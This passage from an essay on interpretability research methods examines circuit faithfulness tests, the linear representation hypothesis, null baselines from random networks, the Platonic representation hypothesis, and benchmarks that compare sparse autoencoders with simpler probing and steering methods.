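- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the scores of the full model.
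- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter. To see what an unnecessary connection looks like, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those. Removing a real connection should have a bigger effect than at least 90% of these removals.

The synthetic circuits passed all three tests, but none of the other four circuits passed the equivalence test. The circuit that works out who receives something in a sentence came closest, outperforming the full model on 24% of inputs. The induction circuit failed only the equivalence test. The circuits for later years and for recipients failed all three, and the team could remove about half of the later-years circuit's connections and about a fifth of the recipient circuit's with little effect. The paper is inconsistent about the fourth circuit, which predicts variable names in code. The main text counts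 it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections had a significant effect.

In looser tests, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The later-year and recipient circuits imitated the full model better than random subnetworks 90% of its size. Researchers had clearly found something real, but the idea that a small circuit performs the whole task fails.

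Failing a strict test is better evidence than passing one, because a circuit passes each of these tests unless there is evidence of a flaw. Having too little data therefore makes passing easier. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests. The comparison with random circuits is sounder in this respect because it requires evidence in the circuit's favour.

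### Thresholds fixed in advance

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann wrote out the algorithm the network seemed to use, then tested this explanation on the original network and on four copies trained from different random starting weights.

| Measurement | Threshold | Original network | Retrained copies |
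|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the outputs and the algorithm's | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | Three of four pass |
| Largest difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| The same for ablation | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The original network missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported this as a near miss without moving the threshold. The test could detect a wrong explanation, because the gap became almost a thousand times larger when McCann deliberately damaged one of the network's outputs.

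McCann admits that the other three passes mean nothing. The specification used in these tests was the trained network itself, rewritten and labelled, so its weights could not differ from the network's. The formula for predicting the effects of interventions was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. The real tests were on the retrained copies, and all of these measurements failed there. Fixing a threshold in advance stops researchers from moving it later, but a theory could still pass the test even if it were wrong.

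McCann responded with a new theory that separately trained transformers compute the same function in internal coordinates rotated relative to each other. The theory did well on nine larger language models. A sparse autoencoder trained on one of them described the activations of the others worse than a constant guess, but once McCann rotated the activations to match, it captured 85% to 99% of their variation. Rotation does not account for the original explanation's failure, though, because McCann had already allowed for rotations when comparing the weights of the retrained copies, and the copies still failed the test.

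### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is a harder case, because its supporters have changed what it claims. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the original version roughly as follows. For a text t, the activation vector x is

x(t) = f₁(t)v₁ + f₂(t)v₂ + f₃(t)v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction for one feature, and each f is a single number that is zero when the feature is absent. The formula combines two claims, that every feature lies along a line and that an activation vector is a sum of a few features. Engels and colleagues challenged only the first claim.

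The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models, or used existing ones, and grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. They then reconstructed activations using one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the reconstructions from one group showed the days of the week around a circle in the right order. Other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

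A circle is convenient for calculations that wrap around. Seven days spaced evenly around it are about 51° apart, so "two days later" is a turn of about 103°. That turn leads from Saturday to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues intervened on two larger models and concluded that the models use these circles for such calculations.

A defender could reply that a circle is just two one-dimensional features, one for each coordinate. Engels and colleagues therefore called a feature irreducible if rotating or shifting its coordinates cannot split it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might well be independent, and would then count as two features. But if a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 1, its second must be 0, and rotating the axes does not remove this kind of dependence.

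*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes a more radical counterexample. The researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, to memorise a list of tokens and repeat it. They first expected each token to have its own linear subspace, then expected each pair of tokens to have one. They ended up with a third hypothesis, which they call an onion, in which the network uses magnitude to represent the token at each position, roughly as the number 372 holds three digits at three different scales. Any direction cuts across several layers of the onion, so none corresponds to just one position.

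The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, learned only this solution. Networks with 128 or more units learned linear subspaces, though these were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. The result from the smallest networks refutes the claim that all neural networks represent all features linearly. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, which have a different design, are far bigger and learn from ordinary text.

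### When a theory may be revised

An early draft of the paper by Engels and colleagues started a debate about what "linear" meant. They report that it led to general agreement to separate the hypothesis's two claims. Supporters of the hypothesis can then give up the first claim and keep the second. In the revised version, each f is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and each v is a small set of directions. The weekday circle then counts as linear because it lies in a plane.

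This could be a sensible correction or an excuse. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the data, and when it fails, we can't determine by logic alone which assumption to give up. If a linear probe can't find a feature, a defender of the hypothesis can blame the choice of layer, the labels or the amount of data, and will sometimes be right.

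Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, proposed judging a revision by whether it makes new predictions and whether some of them succeed. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it should be. They later tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and the problem turned out to be Newton's theory.

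The revised linear hypothesis from Engels and colleagues still rules out some representations, because it allows only irreducible features with few dimensions. If features could have any number of dimensions, every possible activation would fit, since the whole activation space is itself a linear space. The revised hypothesis also excludes onion representations. Supporters can reasonably limit it to large language models to avoid this counterexample, but then it no longer covers all networks.

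The theory has also led to new predictions. One was that models would use the circles in calculations, and the interventions supported this. Another comes from a common extension of the theory, in which the whole circle is meaningful, not just the seven points on it. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might then represent Monday night. Engels and colleagues had found some sign of this, since mentioning an early hour moved a day's representation towards the previous day, and mentioning a late hour moved it towards the next.

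Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea, mainly on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved an activation from an early layer around the curve in equal steps. If the curve were a continuous scale, the model's behaviour should have changed steadily. Instead, it changed little near each day's average and quickly in between. The behaviour changed more smoothly when they moved an activation from a late layer, but they expected late layers to reflect the model's prediction more than its concept of a day.

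They then looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. Stating the time of day moved a representation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing an activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for events such as a train's departure. The researchers also compared late hours with early ones to find a direction off the circle, and pushing the activation in that direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either, and in almost 33,000 excerpts from web pages the representations stayed in seven clusters.

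The prediction of a continuous circle failed on the theory's best-known example. This doesn't refute the revised hypothesis, because seven clusters arranged around a circle still need a plane. Someone could now revise the extension to say that the model stores seven separate states in a circular order. Lakatos's test applies to that revision too. The revision should predict twelve stable regions for the months, which researchers could check with the same method.

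### Whether a young field should wait for tests

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young to depend on this kind of testing. Biologists had to discover cells before they could count them. Testing one hypothesis against another works when one of them is probably right, but interpretability researchers may not have thought of the right hypothesis yet. For example, a nineteenth-century physicist comparing explanations of why the Sun shines would have left out nuclear physics, because it hadn't been developed yet.

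They also distrust metrics, because a paper can measure something precisely without showing that it tracks the property of interest. In one of their own projects, a new way of training dictionaries looked promising on summary statistics, and they didn't discover that the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features. For exploratory work, they suggest looking for structure too detailed to be noise or a product of the measuring method, such as the cells Robert Hooke saw through his microscope. They accept that saliency maps often fail this standard, because much of the detail in the maps comes from the original image.

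This is a good account of how researchers find things. The weekday circle is the kind of striking pattern Olah and Jermyn have in mind, and it was real. But finding the circle did not establish what it meant, and the natural reading of it as a continuous scale turned out to be wrong.

The main objection to their view is that, without benchmarks, which ideas get attention depends on fashion. Famous groups get attention whatever they publish, while an unknown researcher with an odd idea has no quick way to show that it works. A field can also stay in this state for a long time. Noam Chomsky published *The Minimalist Program* in 1995, and linguists still call it a program, not a theory. Benchmarks have drawbacks too, since people may spend their time improving old methods to gain a few points. But a small team can build a benchmark in a few months and replace it when it stops being useful.

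Olah and Jermyn's argument is mostly about the search for hypotheses, and they do not oppose quantitative tests where appropriate. Their argument is a much weaker defense of a paper that already has a hypothesis and claims it holds for every network.

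## Baselines from systems that lack the claimed mechanism

Researchers can often measure how likely a result would be if their theory were false. They run the same analysis on a system known to lack the claimed mechanism and use what they find as the null baseline.

The best-known example comes from brain imaging. In 2009, as Méloux and colleagues recount, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested each spot separately without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false alarm one time in a thousand, running it on 8,000 spots will give about eight false alarms.

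Méloux and colleagues found an analogue of the dead salmon result in a language model. They replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it would have in the salmon study. It would not remove the probe's result, because the activations did contain information the probe could use. Random weights scramble a sentence, but sentences with different words still produce different activations.

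### The test step by step

For any method that produces a score, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record the score.
2. Make B randomised versions of the network, for example 100 copies with fresh random weights.
3. Run exactly the same method on each, including any search for the best layer or setting.
4. Count how many randomised versions score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate p = (1 + that count) ÷ (B + 1).
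5. Separately, report how far the trained network's score is above the average randomised score.

The p-value is roughly the chance that a network that has learned nothing would score this high. It is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k of the n randomised copies score at least as high as the trained network. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network as one more draw, so p is never zero. With 20 randomised copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 copies are enough for a result to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

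Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 78% accuracy on 1,000 sentences, half of them positive. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the result is almost 18 standard errors above chance. But the same probe averages 75% on 100 random networks, and seven of them reach 78% or more. Counting the trained network, eight of the 101 networks score at least that high, so p = 8/101 = 0.079. Training has added about 3 points to the random networks' average, far less than the 28-point gap over guessing.

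The size of the difference matters because a small p-value can accompany a trivial effect. If the random networks had all scored between 74% and 75.9%, a trained network with 76% would have beaten all of them. The p-value would then be 1/101, or about 0.0099, for a gain of about one point.

The invented numbers resemble the results Méloux and colleagues got when they ran the test on the real BERT. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.

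### What to randomise

Different baselines answer different questions:

| What researchers change | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The design of the network and its inputs | Does the result depend on training? |
| All the weights except the tokens' starting vectors | The above, plus whatever the starting vectors contain | Do the layers add anything? |
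| The labels, by shuffling them | The inputs | Does the result depend on the real link between inputs and labels? |
| The axes of the activation space, by a random rotation | All distances between activations | Are the neurons special, or would other directions do as well? |
| The amount of training, by using an earlier checkpoint | The design and some of the learning | Did the result appear along with the ability it is meant to explain? |
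| Which inputs belong together, when comparing two networks | Each network's own activations | Do the networks agree about the same inputs? |

A baseline can be useless if it leaves the score unchanged by design. Rotating the activation space doesn't affect what an ordinary linear probe can read, so the probe would score the same on rotated activations even if it had found something important. A baseline can also be too easy to beat. Almost any analysis will score better on a language model than on pure noise.

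The right baseline depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher claims that a circuit explains how a model continues repeated text. A copy of the model with random weights would be a weak comparison, since it can't produce coherent text. A checkpoint from just before the model acquired the skill would be better. If the explanation fits that checkpoint equally well, it probably doesn't explain the skill.

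### Saliency maps on networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made these baselines popular with a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised an image network's weights one block at a time, starting from the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original. A map that explains what the network learned should change as random weights replace the learned ones.

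The study's results were mixed, although people often cite it as though it had discredited saliency maps in general. The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient and gives cleaner pictures, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its combination with GradCAM failed too.

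Two other methods were harder to classify. Both multiply a gradient by the input, so the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. The absolute values remained correlated with those in the original map, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost immediately, which someone looking at the picture could easily have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels and did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a network, and found that it closely resembled some of the maps.

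In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images could explain the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and so does the correct map for a random network that responds only to strokes. The two maps then agree even if the method is faithful to both networks.

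They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one, the network had to classify a shape added to an image of a digit. In another, the input was two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's map highlighted the relevant object.

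This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the network. But for ordinary photographs of a single object, a user still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more broadly that passing such a test is only a minimal requirement. That seems right, because both methods they studied passed the new version, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

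### Control tasks for probes

Testing a probe on a network with random weights shows how well the probe can score when the network is untrained, but not how much of a probe's score comes from what the probe itself learned. A large probe might learn the task by itself from the labelled examples and would then score well on any activations that identify the word.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 12. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

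A linear probe and a small neural network both identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. On the random labels, the linear probe reached about 71% and the neural network about 93%. The neural network's score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were considerably more selective, meaning that their accuracy fell further on the random labels.

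Control tasks and random networks are not substitutes for each other. A linear part-of-speech probe with good selectivity might do as well on a random network as on the trained one, since most English words usually appear as one part of speech and random weights preserve much of the information about which word was given.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a more serious case, because researchers have used their readable dictionary entries as evidence for the superposition hypothesis. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used the trained models and three random versions: the model before training, a version with every weight matrix replaced by noise of the same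 average and spread, and a version randomized the same way except that it kept the trained token embeddings.

Another control gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Two occurrences of the word "dog" therefore had unrelated vectors, so the SAE had no consistent input to represent.

To score an SAE, the researchers sampled 100 of its entries and had a large language model describe each one from the text that activated it most. The language model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

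On the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed activations with broadly similar accuracy for both versions. In the smallest models, random versions scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The gap in small models fits an earlier finding by Anthropic that such scores could distinguish random from trained one-layer transformers.

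The entries differed, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread across tokens. In random models, most entries responded to one or a few tokens, and this didn't change with depth. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as they should if they represent something more abstract than a word. An entry for the token "dog" scores well because it is easy to describe, but researchers don't need an SAE to find it.

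The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which many readers took as an attack on SAEs. The revised version makes the narrower claim that high average scores do not guarantee that an SAE has found learned features. It accepts that some entries from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and it calls the usual metrics useful but insufficient. This position fits the evidence much better. The experiment undermines the argument that if people can understand an SAE's entries, the SAE has found what the network learned. It does not settle whether a particular entry reflects something the network learned.

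### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues separate four problems that people tend to group together as "fragility":

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the random seed or the sample of data, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for it. The salmon belongs here.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly, for instance because the researchers allowed only linear features and the network uses others.
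- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** The researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, such as reporting that a probe can read a property as evidence that the network computes it.

Null baselines mainly address mismatches between what researchers measure and what they claim. They show that a probe's accuracy includes the contribution of information that was already in the input. They help much less with non-identifiability, and mathematicians have proved that some flexible methods can find an explanation in any random network.

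### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Baselines are especially important for judging the theory that different networks converge on the same representation, because all the direct evidence for it is similarity scores. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks are recovering the objects that cast them.

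"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues mainly that a network that must do many things well has fewer workable representations to choose from than a network that does one thing. It also argues that larger networks are more likely to find a representation that works for everything.

Language models and vision models take different inputs, so the researchers compared them using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images whose activations in the vision model were most similar to its own. They did the same for its caption with the language model. The score is the share of the ten that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the images.

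Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher on similarity to vision models, and the relationship was close to linear. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. But the highest score between vision and language was only 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues asked whether the rest was noise or a major difference still to explain. They also acknowledged that some information exists in only one medium. For example, a belief in free speech is hard to show in a photograph.

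If the two models had nothing in common, the expected score would be 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is well above chance but far below what a shared model of reality would produce.

### The Aristotelian reply

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked whether the trend toward greater similarity among larger models would survive a proper null baseline. They found two reasons why this trend might appear even if larger models are not more alike.

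Width is one factor that can inflate scores on global similarity measures, which use the distances between all the inputs and not just the lists of neighbours. The most common of these measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA). When activations have many dimensions and there are few inputs, CKA gives a positive score even for unrelated random data, and the score rises with the number of dimensions. Some of the models in the comparison had eight times as many dimensions as there were images. The neighbour score doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of inputs.

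Depth can also raise the score. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144, which is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the whole analysis including the search over layers, and did this many times. They took the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded as a threshold, and rescaled the real score:

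calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Negative results count as zero, and a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall layout or even on the distances between close neighbours. They named this weaker theory after Aristotle, Plato's student, because it concerns relations between things.

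### Which part of the convergence survives

Later work has weakened both parts of that conclusion. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold tends to follow the layer with the highest chance score, which may not be the layer where the two models agree.

Suppose a small language model has an observed CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has an observed CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. The observed score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.10/0.60 = 0.17.

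Something like this happened in real models. The researchers measured the correlation between size and CKA within four families of language models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, but otherwise processed the data as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any model family. Whether the overall layout converges is therefore still an open question, but the evidence that it does is thin. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, and even a perfect trend across three points could arise by chance. For BLOOMZ, the trends in both CKA and the neighbour score at middle depth reversed when the researchers did not clip extreme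 activations.

The models do agree about neighbours, but only coarsely. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is the nearest 1%. In a collection that small, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, and a language model will match the car to the same one for lack of alternatives. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million images, the vision model could find a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

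A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, because the chance score fell even faster. But it means agreement on fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, which does not amount to a shared representation, however small the p-value. Papers therefore have to report the size of an effect as well as its distance from the baseline.

The lower score is partly explained by the test becoming harder. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the larger collection as neighbours, the score stayed about the same. But pairs of models of the same type, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. So fine-grained agreement is possible, but it is mostly absent between vision and language models.

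They also checked whether the trend with ability had continued since 2024. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer language models were no more similar to vision models than the strongest examples of the old trend, and the scores seemed to have levelled off. The trend partly continued when ability was measured in ways closer to predicting text.

The remaining evidence shows that vision and language models agree, far more often than chance, about which broad kinds of things are similar, and that this agreement grew with ability among the models available in 2024. This is interesting because the language models had never seen an image, but it gives little support to the claim that all networks are converging on one model of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that even perfect alignment would show only that two networks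 organise their inputs similarly, not what those networks represent.

### When a match with the baseline is not a refutation

It is often a mistake to treat a theory as refuted when a random network scores as well as a trained one, because the random network may also have the claimed mechanism. It has learned nothing, but it passes on much of the structure in its inputs.

In a toy example, Heap and colleagues generated three signals that were rarely active together, compressed them into two dimensions and passed the result through a small random network. The sparse pattern was still recognisable in the output. Language is full of rare words and topics, so an SAE trained on a random transformer may correctly describe sparse structure that came from the text. The researchers also think random networks might add such structure themselves, and they leave the question open.

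Under Bayes' rule, a score that is equally likely with and without the mechanism has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose a reader gave superposition a 30% chance, then raised this to 60% on learning that SAE entries were easy to interpret. The random baseline is a reason to return to 30%, but not to drop to 5%, because the metric could not have detected whether superposition was present.

A match between the baseline and the trained model counts against the theory only if the theory predicts a gap and the metric can show one. According to Heap and colleagues, an earlier study found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. They suggest that a concept such as a fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, may not correspond to a sparse pattern in the record of a game the way a topic does in text. If a random network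 can't get the concept from its input, finding it in a trained network is stronger evidence that the network learned it.

Beating a baseline rules out only the explanation that the baseline represents. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways besides the claimed mechanism, including the size of its weights, so Heap and colleagues matched their random weights to the trained ones matrix by matrix. For claims about single neurons, the relevant comparison is often with random directions in the same trained network, which controls for everything except the choice of neuron.

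These baselines are often most useful for measuring how much training adds. Méloux and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which a probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. Some people had taken the original result as evidence that the model contains a map of the world. In a small Pythia model, the tokens' starting vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference at the last layer was about 25 standard deviations. The model does learn something about geography in its layers, but most of the location information was already in the starting vectors for the place names.

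## Comparison with simpler methods

An SAE might do far better on a trained network than on a random one and still not be worth using, because a simpler method might do the same job. To check this, researchers need a rival baseline, the result that a simpler method or account achieves on the same task and system. The random network provides a null baseline instead, since researchers apply the same method to a different system.

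Suppose an SAE entry picks out legal passages with 95% accuracy in a trained model and 60% in a random one. If a program that counts words such as "plaintiff" also gets 95%, an SAE isn't necessary for finding legal passages. But the program's accuracy only shows that the passages are easy to find, so the entry might still play a part in how the model handles legal text.

Comparisons of this kind used to be rare. In 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. There were four, and Casper judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. Four papers is a tiny sample, but choosing them by title kept Casper from picking the worst examples.

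### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison tunes the new method and the simpler one equally. Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance moves any score up or down by about 2 points. A researcher who tries 20 settings of one method and reports the best will, on average, make it look almost 4 points better than the other, tried once. The usual safeguard is to choose the settings on one set of examples and report the score on another.

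The methods should also have the same data, which is difficult to arrange with SAEs. Researchers train an SAE on an enormous amount of unlabelled text, while a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples. A fair test therefore lets the researcher use the same labels to pick SAE entries.

Researchers should choose the task before they know the results. A useless method will beat simpler methods on a few of 100 tasks by luck, and a paper that reported only those few would make the method look successful.

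### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of SAEs had no baseline for comparison. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) described SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Anthropic then put a version of the model with this feature amplified online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on the bridge's toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

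This method, called steering, changes a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Anthropic stressed that the demonstration used neither a prompt telling the model to pretend nor fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. It called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Anthropic described how steering differs from these alternatives but did not measure whether it worked better.

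At least three comparisons were missing. Anthropic could have asked the model to keep mentioning the bridge, or fine-tuned it on text about the bridge. It could also have averaged the activations for passages about the bridge, subtracted the average for other passages, and steered with the resulting direction. This last method, called difference in means, needs no SAE. Each comparison should also have measured how much the change damaged the rest of the answer.

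The demonstration showed that the entry affects what the model writes, and it didn't need comparisons with simpler methods to do so. Readers did need those comparisons to conclude that SAEs were a good way to control models, or that the entry was the unit the model itself uses to represent the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether their entries faithfully captured the model's computations.

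### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparisons on a large scale in *AxBench*. They tested two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels that a language model had written for SAE entries, then generated 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

In the detection task, each method had to recognise passages containing the concept. To make this harder, some passages without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

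In the steering task, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which later used the same scale, gives some examples. A model steered towards alcohol translated "good evening" into French correctly, then added a warning to drink responsibly. It got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. A model steered towards China answered a question about visiting Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It got full marks for the concept but zero overall.

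The average results in AxBench were:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with entries chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
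| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

The SAE's poor detection score comes mostly from using the wrong entries. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose entries, the score rose to 0.917, about the same as counting words, which involves no neural network. Choosing entries this way did not improve steering. Linear probes were excellent at detection but even worse than SAEs at steering, so how well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it can control it.

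The comparison was reasonably fair. The researchers tuned each method separately, choosing the steering strength on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half. They had an interest in the outcome because they were introducing their own method, but prompting and fine-tuning beat that method too. The main problem was the labels. If a label is wrong, steering with the SAE pushes the model towards whatever the entry really represents and fails, while a prompt only has to mention the words in the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' scores.

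### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing, where they hoped SAEs would outperform simpler methods. If SAE entries match the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to a few entries should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data than one that can use every activation. This should help most when training examples are scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled, or when the test examples differ from the training ones.

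They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods. They wanted to know how much a researcher who already had the ordinary methods would gain from SAEs:

1. Train the five ordinary methods, choose the best one on validation data, and score it on test data.
2. Add SAE probes to the options and repeat.
3. Subtract the first test score from the second.

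With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. When data were scarce or unbalanced, adding SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance. Validation data would be misleading for wrong labels and changed test examples, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a standard linear probe (logistic regression) in those cases. The SAE probe generally did worse. One SAE entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French.

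Several early successes shrank or disappeared when the researchers improved the baselines. At first, both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text, and SAE probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could too. Subhash and Josh, the study's two lead researchers, write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs also seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only because the pair had picked the best method by its test score. Using validation data, they couldn't reliably tell which method would win.

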